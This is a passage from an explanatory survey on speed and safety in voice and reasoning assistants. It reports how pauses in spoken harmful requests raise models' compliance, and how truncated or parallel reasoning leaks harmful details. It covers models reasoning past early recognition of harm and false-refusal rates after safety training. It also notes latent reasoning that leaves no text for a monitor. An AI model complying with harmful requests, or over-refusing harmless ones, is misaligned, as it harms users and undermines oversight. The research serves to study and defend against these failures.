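Longer pauses lead to more premature responses partly by definition, since they leave more time to speak too soon. The length of pause that triggers these responses is more informative. PersonaPlex spoke early in 33% of sessions when the pause lasted half a second. VoiceChat-11B never did at that length, but spoke early in 41% of sessions when the pause lasted a full second. FLM-Audio's rate rose from 10% at one second to 96% at one and a half seconds.

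VoiceChat-11B is the most worrying case for anyone approving a system, because an evaluator who tested only uninterrupted requests would have missed that a pause makes the model less safe. It was by far the safest model on requests spoken without a pause, engaging with 3 of the 98 harmful ones. With a 1.5-second pause, it engaged with 12, while its engagement with benign requests hardly changed.

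The size of these effects is uncertain. Each model received each recording once, so each rate for harmful requests is based on 98 sessions. If the two sets of sessions are treated as independent, the standard error of PersonaPlex's 13-point rise is about 7 points, and the evidence for Moshi's 11-point rise is weaker. Three of the four models moved in the same direction, which is more persuasive than either rise alone.

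Speaking early also doesn't always lead to harmful help. After a half-second pause, PersonaPlex spoke early in a third of sessions, yet its harmful engagement rate was 59%, about the same as with no pause. A model can start talking, hear the rest of the request and decline. The most useful next step would be to find out whether harmful engagement was concentrated in the sessions where the model spoke early, which the published rates don't show.

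To check whether a long pause confuses a model wherever it falls, Xiao and colleagues took 25 harmful requests whose aim becomes clear before the last words, and moved the 1.5-second pause from before that point to after it. PersonaPlex engaged with 13 of the 25 requests with no pause, 20 with the early pause and 15 with the late one. The figures for VoiceChat-11B were 1, 5 and 2. FLM-Audio's engagement fell from 13 to 5 with the early pause and stayed at 13 with the late one. For Moshi the figures were 9, 12 and 11, so the position of the pause made almost no difference.

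Moving the pause also returned premature responses to their no-pause level in all four models, but this is weak evidence because the audio before the reveal was then identical to the version without a pause. The engagement figures are stronger evidence. They suggest that the position of the silence matters for three of the models, though for VoiceChat-11B the difference is only three requests.

The benchmark used one synthetic voice and clean silence, whereas real speakers say "um", breathe and trail off. It covered only open models, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT's or Google's voice products behave. An automated judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored every session. Its scores on a repeat run matched the first run 97.6% of the time, which shows that the scoring was consistent but not that it was correct.

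The loose definition of engagement is probably the most important limitation. Xiao and colleagues chose it because a stricter one based on completed tasks produced too few cases in their pilot runs. A model that used the pause to ask "what should the piece be about?" could count as engaging with a harmful request even if it gave no harmful information. Some of the measured rise may come from such questions.

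### When the assistant should interrupt

The safety cases in *DuplexAct* require the model to interrupt the user, although readers of LateIntent-Bench might conclude that an assistant should always let the speaker finish. These cases cover household hazards such as fire, poisoning and carbon monoxide, and driving hazards such as texting or typing an address into a navigation system at the wheel. To pass, the model has to start speaking at least one second before the user finishes and say more than three words. A second model then judges whether the interruption identified the danger and explained either why it was dangerous or what to do instead.

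Current models almost never interrupt with a useful warning. In tests of four commercial models on about 200 spoken safety cases each, GPT-Realtime-2.1 interrupted 12 times, Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime once, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice never. The published counts imply that none of these 13 interruptions contained a useful warning. The open model Moshi interrupted in 92 cases, and none of its interruptions was useful either.

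GPT-Realtime-2.1's interruptions typically began 1.9 seconds before a warning became appropriate under the benchmark's criteria, so many were probably ordinary premature responses that happened to occur during a dangerous story. Moshi would have scored a respectable 46% on a benchmark that measured only whether the model interrupted.

These tests also used synthetic speech. They took place in September 2026 and didn't include GPT‑Live or Gemini 3.8 Live, so newer products may do better. The same four commercial models stayed silent in 89% to nearly 100% of the cases where *DuplexAct* required them to wait, but a designer can't assume that a model that is good at waiting will also interrupt when it should.

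An early warning and an early acceptance both rest on incomplete information, but mistakes in the two cases have very different consequences. We can again compare them to seconds of waiting. Suppose that an unnecessary warning is as bad as a 5-second wait and a missed one is as bad as a 1,000-second wait. The assistant should then interrupt whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.5%. Now suppose that starting early on an ordinary request saves 1.5 seconds, while starting to help with a harmful one is as bad as a 1,000-second wait. The assistant should then start early only if the chance that the request will turn out to be harmful is below about 0.15%. A single setting for how readily the model speaks can't satisfy both conditions, so the system needs a separate test for danger to the user.

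### Waiting, asking and saying something neutral

Except for warnings, the safest choice is usually to wait. The results for VoiceChat-11B show that tolerating half a second of silence isn't enough, because people pause for longer than that while they look for a word. The pauses in *DuplexAct* last between 0.2 and 1.0 seconds, so the commercial models' good results there don't show how they would handle a 1.5-second pause.

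A longer silence limit slows every reply, including replies to people who have obviously finished. A better approach combines the limit with a check on whether the request sounds complete. "Could you help me draft a news piece about" is plainly unfinished, so the assistant can wait several seconds for the rest. A check based on grammar will miss some unfinished requests, though. In one type of request in *DuplexAct*, the user asks for a flight to Sydney in what could have been a complete sentence, then switches to sorting out the hotel first. The assistant can start reasoning about flights while it listens, but it shouldn't book one until it is reasonably sure the user has finished.

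If the silence continues, the assistant can ask for the missing part. It can still decline after asking "what's the piece about?", but if it asks "sure, what's the topic?", it has already agreed to the request. Designers who use LateIntent-Bench should score clarifying questions separately. Otherwise they may train a model to avoid these questions, which are often the right response.

The assistant can also signal that it is listening with a short sound or phrase. *DuplexAct* allows up to three words for this, such as "mhm", and the user is expected to keep speaking. The commercial models gave a suitable signal in fewer than 4% of the cases that needed one, so a designer may have to add this behaviour. A short list of approved phrases is safer than letting the model improvise. "Sure" is as short as "mhm", but it sounds like consent. Saying it may also make the model more likely to go on and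 help, because a language model continues from its own earlier words.

Even "mhm" can mislead a caller. If she says "so I'll just take a double dose tonight" and the assistant replies "mhm", she may well hear it as agreement. The assistant should interrupt her with a warning instead.

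## Cutting the reasoning short

The time budget for the caller with two medicines was 12.4 seconds, which allows about 620 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens a second. If a full answer needs 1,500 tokens, as in the earlier example, the model has to answer about 40% of the way through, so the budget helps only if the model has a usable answer by then.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics and programming problems in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*. They first let each model reason to the end to measure the full length of its reasoning. Then they cut the same reasoning at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that length, inserted an interruption and let the model continue. In the interruption, they either ended the reasoning and required an answer, asked the model to hurry, or corrected the problem itself.

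The main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B (an open model from OpenAI) and Magistral-Small-1.2. The problems came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems), the AIME mathematics competition and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks).

### Hard stops

On all four sets of problems, the models were generally more accurate the later the researchers stopped them, so they behaved roughly like anytime algorithms. On programming tasks, though, Magistral did slightly better when stopped late than when allowed to finish. Model size made little difference except on AIME, where larger versions of Qwen3 did better.

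The effect of stopping early on accuracy depends on the difficulty of the problem. Wu and colleagues grouped AIME problems by the length of the full reasoning. Stopping early had almost no effect on the shortest group for the three main models, but it clearly reduced accuracy in the middle groups. It changed little in the longest group, because the models got most of those problems wrong anyway.

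The project page for UC Berkeley's *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* reports that accuracy doesn't drop much when a model is stopped halfway through its reasoning. Much of this apparent robustness comes from what the researchers call reasoning leakage, in which the model keeps reasoning inside its answer. On hard problems, answers after an early stop were up to ten times as long as normal ones. The researchers then tried to prevent leakage by also writing the opening of the answer for the model, such as the start of the box that holds a mathematical result. Mathematics answers became shorter and accuracy fell sharply. On programming tasks, the models kept reasoning in code comments. These comments, which included "So I'm stuck again," ran to dozens of lines in one program.

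Stopping the reasoning early may save no time if it causes leakage. If an answer grows from its normal 70 tokens to 700, the user waits an extra 12.6 seconds for the full answer. Leakage can also put a wrong conclusion before the right one, and a voice assistant would speak them in that order. When the researchers forced the small model Qwen3-1.7B to give a woman's age, it answered 12, then worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 24.

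Cutting the reasoning short can also make the answer unsafe. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAVeR²* that a model's reasoning may contain harmful details even when its final answer is a refusal. If a hard stop moved those details into the answer, users would see them even when the operator normally hides the reasoning.

### Telling the model to hurry

A gentler approach is to request a quick answer without forcing the model to stop. Wu and colleagues did this by inserting a sentence, phrased as the model's own thought, saying that the user wanted the solution as soon as possible. Accuracy stayed close to normal on the easier problems but dropped by up to 30% on AIME and LiveCodeBench, because the models sometimes stopped reasoning within a few tokens. The researchers call this "panic", and it accounted for over 90% of the new errors when the request came 30% of the way through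 the reasoning.

The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B panicked, meaning that it stopped reasoning almost immediately after the request.

| Share of reasoning completed | AIME | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

In one example, GPT-OSS had to find the probability that a lottery player had won the grand prize, given that she had won something. It had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize. After the request to hurry, it divided 1/210 by 115/210 in its answer and got 1/105 instead of 1/115, an error that a quick check would have caught.

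Larger models aren't necessarily safer when told to hurry. GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 52.8% of cases, compared with 30.7% for the 20B version. Larger models may follow the instruction more faithfully, as the researchers observed in two DeepSeek models. When the request came very late, at the 90% point, some models wrote more than they would have without it, because they used tokens responding to it.

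### New information midway

If the caller adds "and I'm pregnant" while the model is reasoning, the model has to revise a chain of thought based on an incomplete question. Wu and colleagues simulated this by giving models an altered problem and correcting it partway through their reasoning. In one programming problem, the correction changed the lowest score a jury could give from 0 to 1.

Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. At the 30% point, about 80% of the errors involved what the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model questions the correction and carries on with its original reasoning. This happened even though the instructions at the start had told the model to expect updates. (A GPT-5-based classifier counted these cases, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 50.)

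When the researchers added a sentence after the correction, again in the model's own voice, saying that it had verified that the update came from the user, most of the problem went away on GSM8K and MATH-500. Performance on AIME and LiveCodeBench improved but remained below normal. With this wording, GPT-OSS never needed more than 110% of its usual reasoning on programming tasks, so revising after a late correction took much less reasoning than starting again.

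This fix is risky if the system labels every update as verified, because it then gives the same credibility to a voice from a television in the background or to text that an attacker has planted in a web page. The system should add the label only after it has checked the source. For a high-stakes question, restarting with the complete request is probably worth the delay, since the model then has no earlier conclusion in front of it. The restart makes the caller wait an extra second for each second the model had already spent reasoning.

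These experiments have important limits because they cover open models on tasks with a single correct answer, and each run had one clearly worded interruption. The researchers couldn't edit the internal reasoning of a commercial model, so they turned off GPT-5.4-Mini's reasoning and had it write its thoughts in the answer instead. All three failures appeared too, but this is weak evidence of how the model behaves when it reasons normally.

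### Whether refusals need the full reasoning

Stopping a model's reasoning early might impair its ability to refuse harmful requests less than its ability to solve mathematics problems. The model may recognise a request for bomb-making instructions immediately, but it can rarely guess the answer to a competition problem.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied this in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful requests, most of them disguised, and 2,885 harmless requests of a kind that models often refuse by mistake. Four classifiers labeled each final answer as a refusal or not.

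For each request, the researchers sampled eight chains of thought and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then generated eight final answers from every partial chain. If *q* is the share of those eight that refuse, their measure of disagreement is

$$4q(1-q)$$

The measure is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Its average was below 0.2 for every model after 20% of the reasoning. The lowest possible value above 0 is 0.44, when one answer differs from the other seven, so all eight answers must have agreed for more than half of the partial chains.

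That agreement doesn't by itself prove that the rest of the reasoning is useless, because a model could comply all eight times at the 20% mark and refuse all eight times at the end. Comparing answers with and without thinking is a more direct test. Ri and colleagues generated 32 answers to each request with thinking on and 32 with it off, and recorded whether most of each set were refusals. The majority was the same in both settings for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request.

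When thinking changed the outcome, no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi-4 tended to comply with more requests of both kinds, while GPT-OSS tended to refuse more of both. The pattern was the same when the researchers varied the amount of reasoning. More reasoning raised compliance in most models, but GPT-OSS complied with fewer requests, whether harmful or harmless. Forcing the models to think past the point where they would normally stop changed little.

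Measurements of safety at different reasoning budgets seem scarce, and the ones here come from four fairly small models. Still, they suggest that an operator can't know in advance whether a shorter budget will make a model refuse more or less often. Stopping early would probably make Qwen3-8B refuse slightly more often and GPT-OSS-20B help with more harmful requests.

The text of the reasoning is also a poor indicator of how much the model is deliberating. In a sample of 500 requests, between 15% and 34% of the reasoning chains switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. The researchers generated 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. For 71% to 92% of the switches, the refusal rate did not change significantly. Most of the other switches changed the refusal rate in the direction the text implied, so real deliberation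 does occur, but rarely.

### Training models to reason about safety

Several training methods nevertheless use reasoning to try to improve safety, some with large reported gains. Ri and colleagues name Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment as prominent examples. Both train a model to reason over explicit safety principles before it decides. A later method, STAR-1, applies a similar idea to open models, using only 1,000 examples of reasoning based on a safety policy.

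In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that STAR-1 lowered Qwen3-8B's average attack success rate on five tests from 41.7% to 16.2%. The model's average score on mathematics, science and programming fell only from 81.3% to 79.6%.

Mao and colleagues found that in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model's reasoning identified the harm early but later justified helping. More than half the time, the justification was that adding a warning would be enough. Their method rewrites the faulty part of such reasoning and trains models on the corrected versions. This reduced Qwen3-32B's average attack success rate from 39.8% to 6.1%, while its average reasoning score fell by less than one point.

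Their main comparison leaves out false refusals, which is an important omission. Ri and colleagues tested nine defences on four models, and none of the 36 combinations lowered both harmful compliance and false refusals. STAR-1 cut Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance from 86.9% to 41.0% but raised its false refusals from 6.0% to 45.5%. On GPT-OSS-20B, it raised harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7% and cut false refusals.

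Lowering both rates is a demanding standard, though, and a defence can help the model tell the two kinds of request apart without meeting it. If a model refused requests at random, its harmful compliance and false refusal rates would add up to 100%. Untrained Qwen3-8B scores 92.9% on this sum, only a little better than chance on these difficult requests. *RAPO* (2026), which rewards a model for matching the depth of its safety reasoning to the risk of the request, lowers the sum to 69.7%. Some of that drop may come from refusing more often, but over-caution is unlikely to explain all of it. On Phi-4-Reasoning, however, the same method raises the sum from 85.8% to 108.8%, which is worse than chance.

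Sun and colleagues report that a newer method improved safety and significantly reduced false refusals in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The method rewards the model separately for assessing the request, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two consistent, and giving useful advice. If these results hold up in independent tests on difficult harmless requests, the trade-off that Ri and colleagues found would be a weakness of particular training methods, not of reasoning in general.

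Safety training can work even if the reasoning a model produces at run time has little effect on its decision. Training changes the whole model, including how inclined it is to refuse when it starts reasoning. A model trained on careful safety analyses might therefore refuse more harmful requests without using the analysis to decide. Ri and colleagues found that two methods of training a model on its own reasoning reduced the number of switches in that reasoning but left the early signs of the model's eventual decision intact.

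The two accounts of how reasoning fails are also compatible. A model's reasoning can identify a request as dangerous when the model is already likely to comply. About three quarters of the switches that Ri and colleagues examined occurred when at least 95% of the sampled answers already fell on the same side. In some of the chains where Mao and colleagues saw a model argue itself out of refusing, the decision may therefore have been settled before the argument began.

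When a system may cut its reasoning short, the position of the safety check matters as much as its quality. One version of Mao and colleagues' method adds a self-check at the end of the reasoning, where a hard stop would remove it. Another rewrites the risk analysis within the reasoning. With full-length reasoning, both versions have an average attack success rate of 11.5% on Qwen3-8B. Designers of systems with tight deadlines should prefer an assessment near the beginning and test it with the stop in place.

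### Choosing a budget

A live system has to limit a model's reasoning by tokens or seconds, not by a percentage such as 30%, because nobody knows in advance how long the full reasoning would be. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) reports accuracy at fixed limits for Qwen3-14B on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives similar figures on the MMMU test for a model that answers questions about images.

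| Reasoning limit in tokens | Qwen3-14B | Skywork-R1V3 |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 50.4% | 68.9% |
| 512 | 60.0% | – |
| 1,024 | – | 61.6% |
| About 2,000 | 70.8% | 67.7% |
| About 4,000 | – | 72.3% |
| About 8,000 | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| About 16,000 | – | 76.0% |

Even a short period of reasoning helps Qwen3-14B. But Skywork-R1V3 is less accurate with 1,024 or 2,000 reasoning tokens than with none, so the time its users spend waiting for that reasoning is wasted. Before setting a limit, an operator should check that the model does better at that limit than in its no-thinking mode.

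Choosing a mode that finishes in time is often better than interrupting one that doesn't. When Carlon and colleagues let GPT-OSS finish reasoning at low or medium effort, it was 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than when they cut high-effort reasoning at the same length. Asking for brevity at the start can also help. An instruction to reason concisely and prioritise an early answer raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, saw panic when they asked models to hurry midway, although they used different models and tasks.

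Stating a number of tokens in the prompt is much less reliable. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. When Carlon and colleagues raised the stated limit 32-fold on one test, the median reasoning length rose only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. The software that runs the model therefore has to enforce the limit.

The token limit also has to leave room for the answer. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes reasoning models that rate how dangerous a text is. With a limit of 16 tokens, they used all 16 on reasoning and returned no rating. With 500, their ratings were almost perfect. If a system treated a missing rating as "safe", the 16-token limit would let every attack through, so a missing rating should always count as a failed check.

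Several signs suggest that a budget is too small:

- Answers get longer as the reasoning limit gets shorter, which suggests that reasoning is leaking into them.
- Many runs reach the limit, or the system returns empty or incomplete answers.
- The system misses fewer deadlines but makes more mistakes. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a game in which teams of models deal with a changing bomb, capped reasoning cut timeouts from 75 to 41 compared with no reasoning, but wrong actions rose from 97 to 109. Without the cap, the success rate nearly doubled, from 30.6% to 59.7%.
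- The model refuses noticeably more or fewer requests than it does when it finishes reasoning. Evaluators should check harmful and harmless requests separately, since the two changes can cancel out in an average.

A model can be highly confident even when its reasoning budget is too small. Carlon and colleagues found that when models answered early and incorrectly, they often put most of the probability on the option they chose. A rule that stops the reasoning as soon as confidence is high would therefore accept many of these wrong answers.

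In *RAPO*'s measurements, safety analysis took up a smaller share of the reasoning as attacks became more complex. On one test, it made up 27.9% of the reasoning before refusals and 15.7% before harmful answers. This doesn't prove that more analysis would have prevented the harmful answers, because a model that is already going to refuse may write more about safety. But it does mean a reasoning budget that works for blatant requests could be too short for disguised ones.

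## Reasoning while the output is going out

A voice assistant that has to start speaking after one second can keep reasoning after it starts. It can alternate between silent reasoning and speech, or do both at once, so a caller asking whether two medicines interact hears something while the model is still working out the answer. Most research on these designs measures accuracy on mathematics problems. One of the few safety tests gave good results, but mainly when the model waited for a safety check before it wrote anything.

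### Spare time during speech

Speech at 150 words a minute is 2.5 words a second, or about 3 tokens. A model that writes 50 tokens a second can use the other 47 for reasoning. In the earlier example, the assistant starts talking after one second and needs 1,500 tokens of reasoning. Talking while it reasons makes it finish reasoning only about two seconds later.

The problem is that little of the reasoning exists when the first words go out. Each spoken word lasts 0.4 seconds, long enough for about 19 more tokens of reasoning. If the assistant stays silent for *d* seconds, the reasoning available by the *n*th word is roughly

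$$R(n)=50d+19n$$

tokens. After one second of silence, the first word can draw on about 70 tokens and the tenth on 240. The time budget for the two medicines was about 620 tokens, which the assistant reaches around its thirtieth word. It can start speaking after a second, but it needs thirty words that don't reveal whether the medicines are safe together.

Many speech models have less time to spare because they also generate tokens that encode the sound. *STITCH* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a model that generates 80 tokens a second. Two seconds of audio take 13 text tokens and 26 speech tokens. The model can generate 160 tokens while that audio plays, which leaves 121 for reasoning. At 50 tokens a second, it would have 61.

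### Alternating between reasoning and speech

Chiang and colleagues trained the speech model GLM-4-Voice to alternate between 100 tokens of silent reasoning and two seconds of speech, so that it reasons while the speech plays. A version called STITCH-R reasons first, which adds 1.25 seconds to the initial wait. Another version, STITCH-S, speaks first, so it starts as quickly as a model that doesn't reason.

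Speaking first did little harm on average, partly because the first chunk of speech usually restated the question. In about 5% of answers to GSM8K's school word problems, STITCH-R's speech included a result that its silent reasoning hadn't yet produced. That share is small for a mathematics tutor but would be large for an assistant that answers questions about medicines.

The researchers also replaced STITCH-R's silent reasoning with text from other models. Text from stronger models made the spoken answers more accurate, and text from the very small Llama-3.2-1B made them less accurate. The speech therefore depends on the silent text, as it must for a safety check in that text to have any effect.

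Slower hardware may remove most of the benefit. When the researchers shortened the reasoning chunks without retraining the model, it needed at least 70 tokens per chunk to beat a model that didn't reason. Hardware that generates 50 tokens a second would allow only 61, though training the model on shorter chunks might help.

The training data has another weakness for safety. Chiang and colleagues removed every example in which the reasoning took more chunks than the spoken answer. This taught the model to finish reasoning before it finished speaking, but it also left the model without practice on questions that need long thought and a short answer, such as "Can I take these two together?"

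### Keeping the speech behind the reasoning

The model in *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) switches much more often, writing two response tokens and then eight reasoning tokens. Its speech can get ahead of the reasoning that should support it, so that the model states a guess. The paper calls this failure anticipation drift. To prevent it, the speech in the training examples begins with introductory phrases while the reasoning starts on the problem itself. A GPT-based checker discarded examples in which a spoken claim came before its derivation.

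Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-while-speaking*, train a model called InterRS to keep a steady rhythm, using examples with about four times as much thinking as speech. The reward for a thinking segment of *L* words, with a target length of *L*₀, is

$$r=\max\left(0,\ 1-\left(\frac{L-L_0}{L_0/2}\right)^2\right)$$

The reward for segment length falls to zero once the segment is 50% longer or shorter than the target. This prevents awkward pauses, but it also discourages the model from stopping to think when it notices a danger. A designer who uses such a reward should exempt safety reasoning from it.

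Another option is to separate reasoning from speaking, as GPT‑Live does. *Mind-Paced Speaking* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of one model, one for each job. The researchers trained the speaking copy on chains of thought with the later steps removed.

Text assistants can use the same idea. In *Plantain*, Liang, Berant and colleagues (2025) train a model to show the user a plan before it works out the answer, which cuts the time to the first response by over 60%. The user can reject a bad plan early, although in the experiments another model played the user. Simply instructing a model to plan first didn't work reliably, because it often went back to finishing all its reasoning before showing anything.

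### Progress remarks

A system can also fill the silence with remarks about its work and give the answer only when the reasoning is complete. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a small, 0.5-billion-parameter model to a larger one that reasons. The small model makes its first remark immediately, using only the user's request. It makes later remarks when the reasoning reaches an intermediate conclusion, or when the previous remark has finished playing and the larger model is still reasoning. When the reasoning ends, the system cancels any remarks it hasn't started.

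This cut the average silence during reasoning from 12.8 seconds to 0.36 seconds. In 50 test cases with three judges each, people preferred it to silence 85% of the time. But the answer came about 4.3 seconds later than it could have, because the system had to finish its current remark first. For the caller whose child has swallowed some tablets, that delay would outweigh the benefit of less silence.

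The remarks can also be wrong. In one example, a rower's boat is leaking and the shore is 64 seconds away. The model treats this as a typing error and outputs that the distance is "actually 64 feet, not 64 seconds". The user corrects it and gets the right answer, 16 litres. Without the correction, the mistaken assumption would have led to 12.8 litres. Ao and colleagues present this kind of interruption as a possible future use, since their system doesn't yet handle it.

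The system adds its spoken remarks to the reasoning before it writes the answer, so that the answer agrees with them. This makes the answer sound coherent, but it may also make the model stick to a mistake it has already made aloud. The first remark is the riskiest because it comes before any reasoning. If someone asks for help with a poisoning and the model begins with "okay, let me work out the dose", it has already accepted the request.

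The table compares each design with similar models that either do no silent reasoning or finish it before they speak. The models and tests differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Spoken-MQA tests models on spoken mathematics questions.

| Design and test | No silent reasoning | Reasoning during speech | All reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| STITCH-R, GSM8K | 35.7% | 58.7% | 64.9% |
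| STITCH-S, GSM8K | 35.7% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| InterRS, average of four tests | 36.9% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| Think-aloud, Spoken-MQA word problems | 74.5% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| Mind-Paced Speaking (speech first), all of Spoken-MQA | 70.6% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| Mind-Paced Speaking (speech first), sums with long numbers | 34.1% | 71.7% | 88.4% |

The last two rows come from the same system on the same test. Sums with long numbers make up only about 7% of Spoken-MQA, so a 17-point loss on them hardly changes the average. When the speaking copy waited for 80 tokens of reasoning, it got 84.9% of these sums right. The loss is probably larger on sums because the answer to a word problem can open by restating the story, while the answer to a sum may start with the number itself. Many safety decisions resemble the sums, because the first word of the answer may be the decision itself, such as "yes".

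Some models reason in their internal states instead of in text. *The Silent Thought* (2026) describes a full-duplex model that does this while the user is speaking. This improved its results on nearly all tasks, but it leaves no written reasoning for a monitor to read.

### Two streams that read each other

Yakushev, Babina and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous Reasoning*, get an ordinary reasoning model to think and write at the same time without retraining it. Their method, AsyncReasoning, works as follows:

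1. The model generates two streams of text in parallel, a private one for thinking and a public one for the response. The researchers call these roles the thinker and the writer.
2. The writer receives the request, then the thoughts so far, then its own response so far, as if the thinking had come first in the usual way. The thinker receives the response before its own thoughts, as if it were part of an earlier turn. Each stream can use the other's newest tokens immediately.
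3. At the end of each paragraph of thinking, or after 20 thinking tokens if that comes sooner, the system asks the model whether its thoughts are sufficient for the next paragraph or formula.
4. The system compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. If "yes" is more likely, both streams continue. Otherwise the writer pauses, and the thinker continues alone until a later check gives "yes".
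5. The system hides the question from both streams so that it doesn't disturb the reasoning. When the thinker finishes, the writer completes the response alone.

The two orderings don't require the model to process everything twice. Many language models encode a token's position by rotating the vectors that represent it. When token *i* looks back at token *j*, the result depends only on the distance between them:

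$$\rho(q,i)\cdot\rho(k,j)=\rho(q,i-j)\cdot k$$

Here *q* and *k* are the vectors that the model compares, and ρ(*v*, *i*) is the vector *v* rotated for position *i*. The software can store each token once and make a block of text appear earlier or later by changing the rotation of *q*. This requires low-level control of the model, which ordinary commercial APIs don't provide.

Qwen3-32B solved 94% of the MATH-500 mathematics problems with AsyncReasoning, the same as when it finished thinking before answering, and 84% without thinking. AsyncReasoning cut the time to the first token of the response from 649 seconds to 4.3. But the response then stalled repeatedly, and a listener would have heard 102 seconds of silence in total, so time to first token alone makes the system look far more responsive than it is.

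If a user adds "and I'm pregnant" while the model is already answering, that detail has to reach both the reasoning stream and the response stream. Yakushev and colleagues tested ways of delivering late information by splitting each MATH-500 problem into two parts and supplying the second while the model was working. Adding the new text to the request and to both streams held up best as the delay grew. A short notice that new input had arrived generally worked less well. Accuracy still fell when the information came later, and the test did not cover information that arrived after the response was complete.

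### The safety test

Yakushev and colleagues then gave Qwen3-32B 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. GPT-4o judged the responses and counted an attack as successful only if the response contained harmful instructions that someone could act on. The delays in the table are medians.

| Setup | Attack success rate | Time to first token | Total silence |
|---|---|---|---|
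| No thinking | 6.5% | 0.1 s | 6.1 s |
| Thinking first | 12.5% | 41.3 s | 61.1 s |
| Thinking first, with a safety prompt | 0.0% | 32.3 s | 45.3 s |
| AsyncReasoning | 10.0% | – | – |
| AsyncReasoning, with a safety prompt | 0.5% | 22.2 s | 35.0 s |

The safety prompt made much more difference than whether the model thought before writing or while writing. It cut the number of successful attacks on AsyncReasoning from 20 to 1. Without the prompt, 25 attacks succeeded against ordinary thinking, and the difference between 20 and 25 could easily be chance. With the prompt, the success rates were 0.0% and 0.5%, a difference of one response, which is also too small to tell the two methods apart.

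The prompt tells the thinker to decide whether the request is safe, legal and ethical before solving it. It also changes the recurring question so that the model should answer "yes" only if it has finished this safety check. The writer therefore usually has to wait for the check. The median wait was 22.2 seconds, about two thirds of the wait for ordinary safety reasoning, so much of the gain in safety may come from waiting.

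Yakushev and colleagues say their approach allows real-time answers to harmless requests. That would justify the extra complexity, because a long wait before a refusal does little harm. But they don't report how long harmless requests are delayed under the safety prompt. The 4.3-second figure comes from mathematics problems with the default prompt, which doesn't require a safety check. Under the safety prompt, the thinker must also validate its final answer repeatedly, which could add further pauses.

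They also didn't measure false refusals. With the safety prompt, the model still solved 93% of MATH-500, but mathematics problems don't resemble harmful requests. A better test would use harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how much of a medicine is poisonous to a dog.

The waits would probably be much shorter on a commercial system. In the mathematics test, the thinking-first model took 649 seconds to write about 3,760 tokens, or roughly 6 tokens a second. If the safety test ran at a similar speed, 22.2 seconds would be enough for about 130 tokens. A model that writes 50 tokens a second would produce those in less than three seconds, and would need less than four for ordinary safety reasoning. An operator might then save only about a second by running the two streams in parallel during the check.

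A useful control would be a model that finishes a short safety check before it starts to write, then continues reasoning in the background as it writes. If it were as safe after the same wait, operators could get the benefit without running two streams during the check.

A second test used the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The attack success rate was 0.0% without thinking, 3.3% with thinking first, 1.2% with AsyncReasoning and 0.0% when AsyncReasoning had the safety prompt. The researchers suggest that AsyncReasoning may be safer than ordinary thinking even without the safety prompt, because the thinker can flag a danger before the writer commits to an answer. A simpler possible explanation is that the writer often acts on only part of the reasoning. Thinking makes this model less safe by default, so using only part of it would put AsyncReasoning between thinking and not thinking, which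 is where it falls on both tests.

### When the writer runs ahead

Yakushev and colleagues classified 19 of the harmful responses that AsyncReasoning gave without the safety prompt. Only one was a race condition, in which the writer started to help before the thinker concluded that the request was unsafe. In 13 cases, the thinker recalled technical details while analysing the request and the writer used them as the answer. In the other five, the thinker explained the danger for educational purposes and the writer turned the explanation into instructions. The one successful attack under the safety prompt also worked this way.

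A faster thinker would have prevented only the race condition. The larger problem is that the writer can read everything the thinker writes, including details that belong only in a risk assessment. Making the writer wait for a decision helps, but it's safer to also hide the entire analysis from the writer when the decision is to refuse.

The yes/no question is also unreliable. When the researchers reversed it, so that "yes" meant pause, the model paused more often, which suggests a bias towards "yes". Under the normal wording, where "yes" means continue, that bias lets the writer continue too soon. The researchers also raised the score for "yes", which reduced delays but made the answers less accurate.

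Small models were the worst affected. On MATH-500, Qwen3-0.6B gave a premature wrong answer 31% of the time, compared with 2% for the 1.7-billion-parameter version. The researchers found no such errors in models with 4 billion parameters or more, but the accuracy figures suggest the problem extends further. The last column of the table below shows the average number of generation steps in which the writer produced nothing. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

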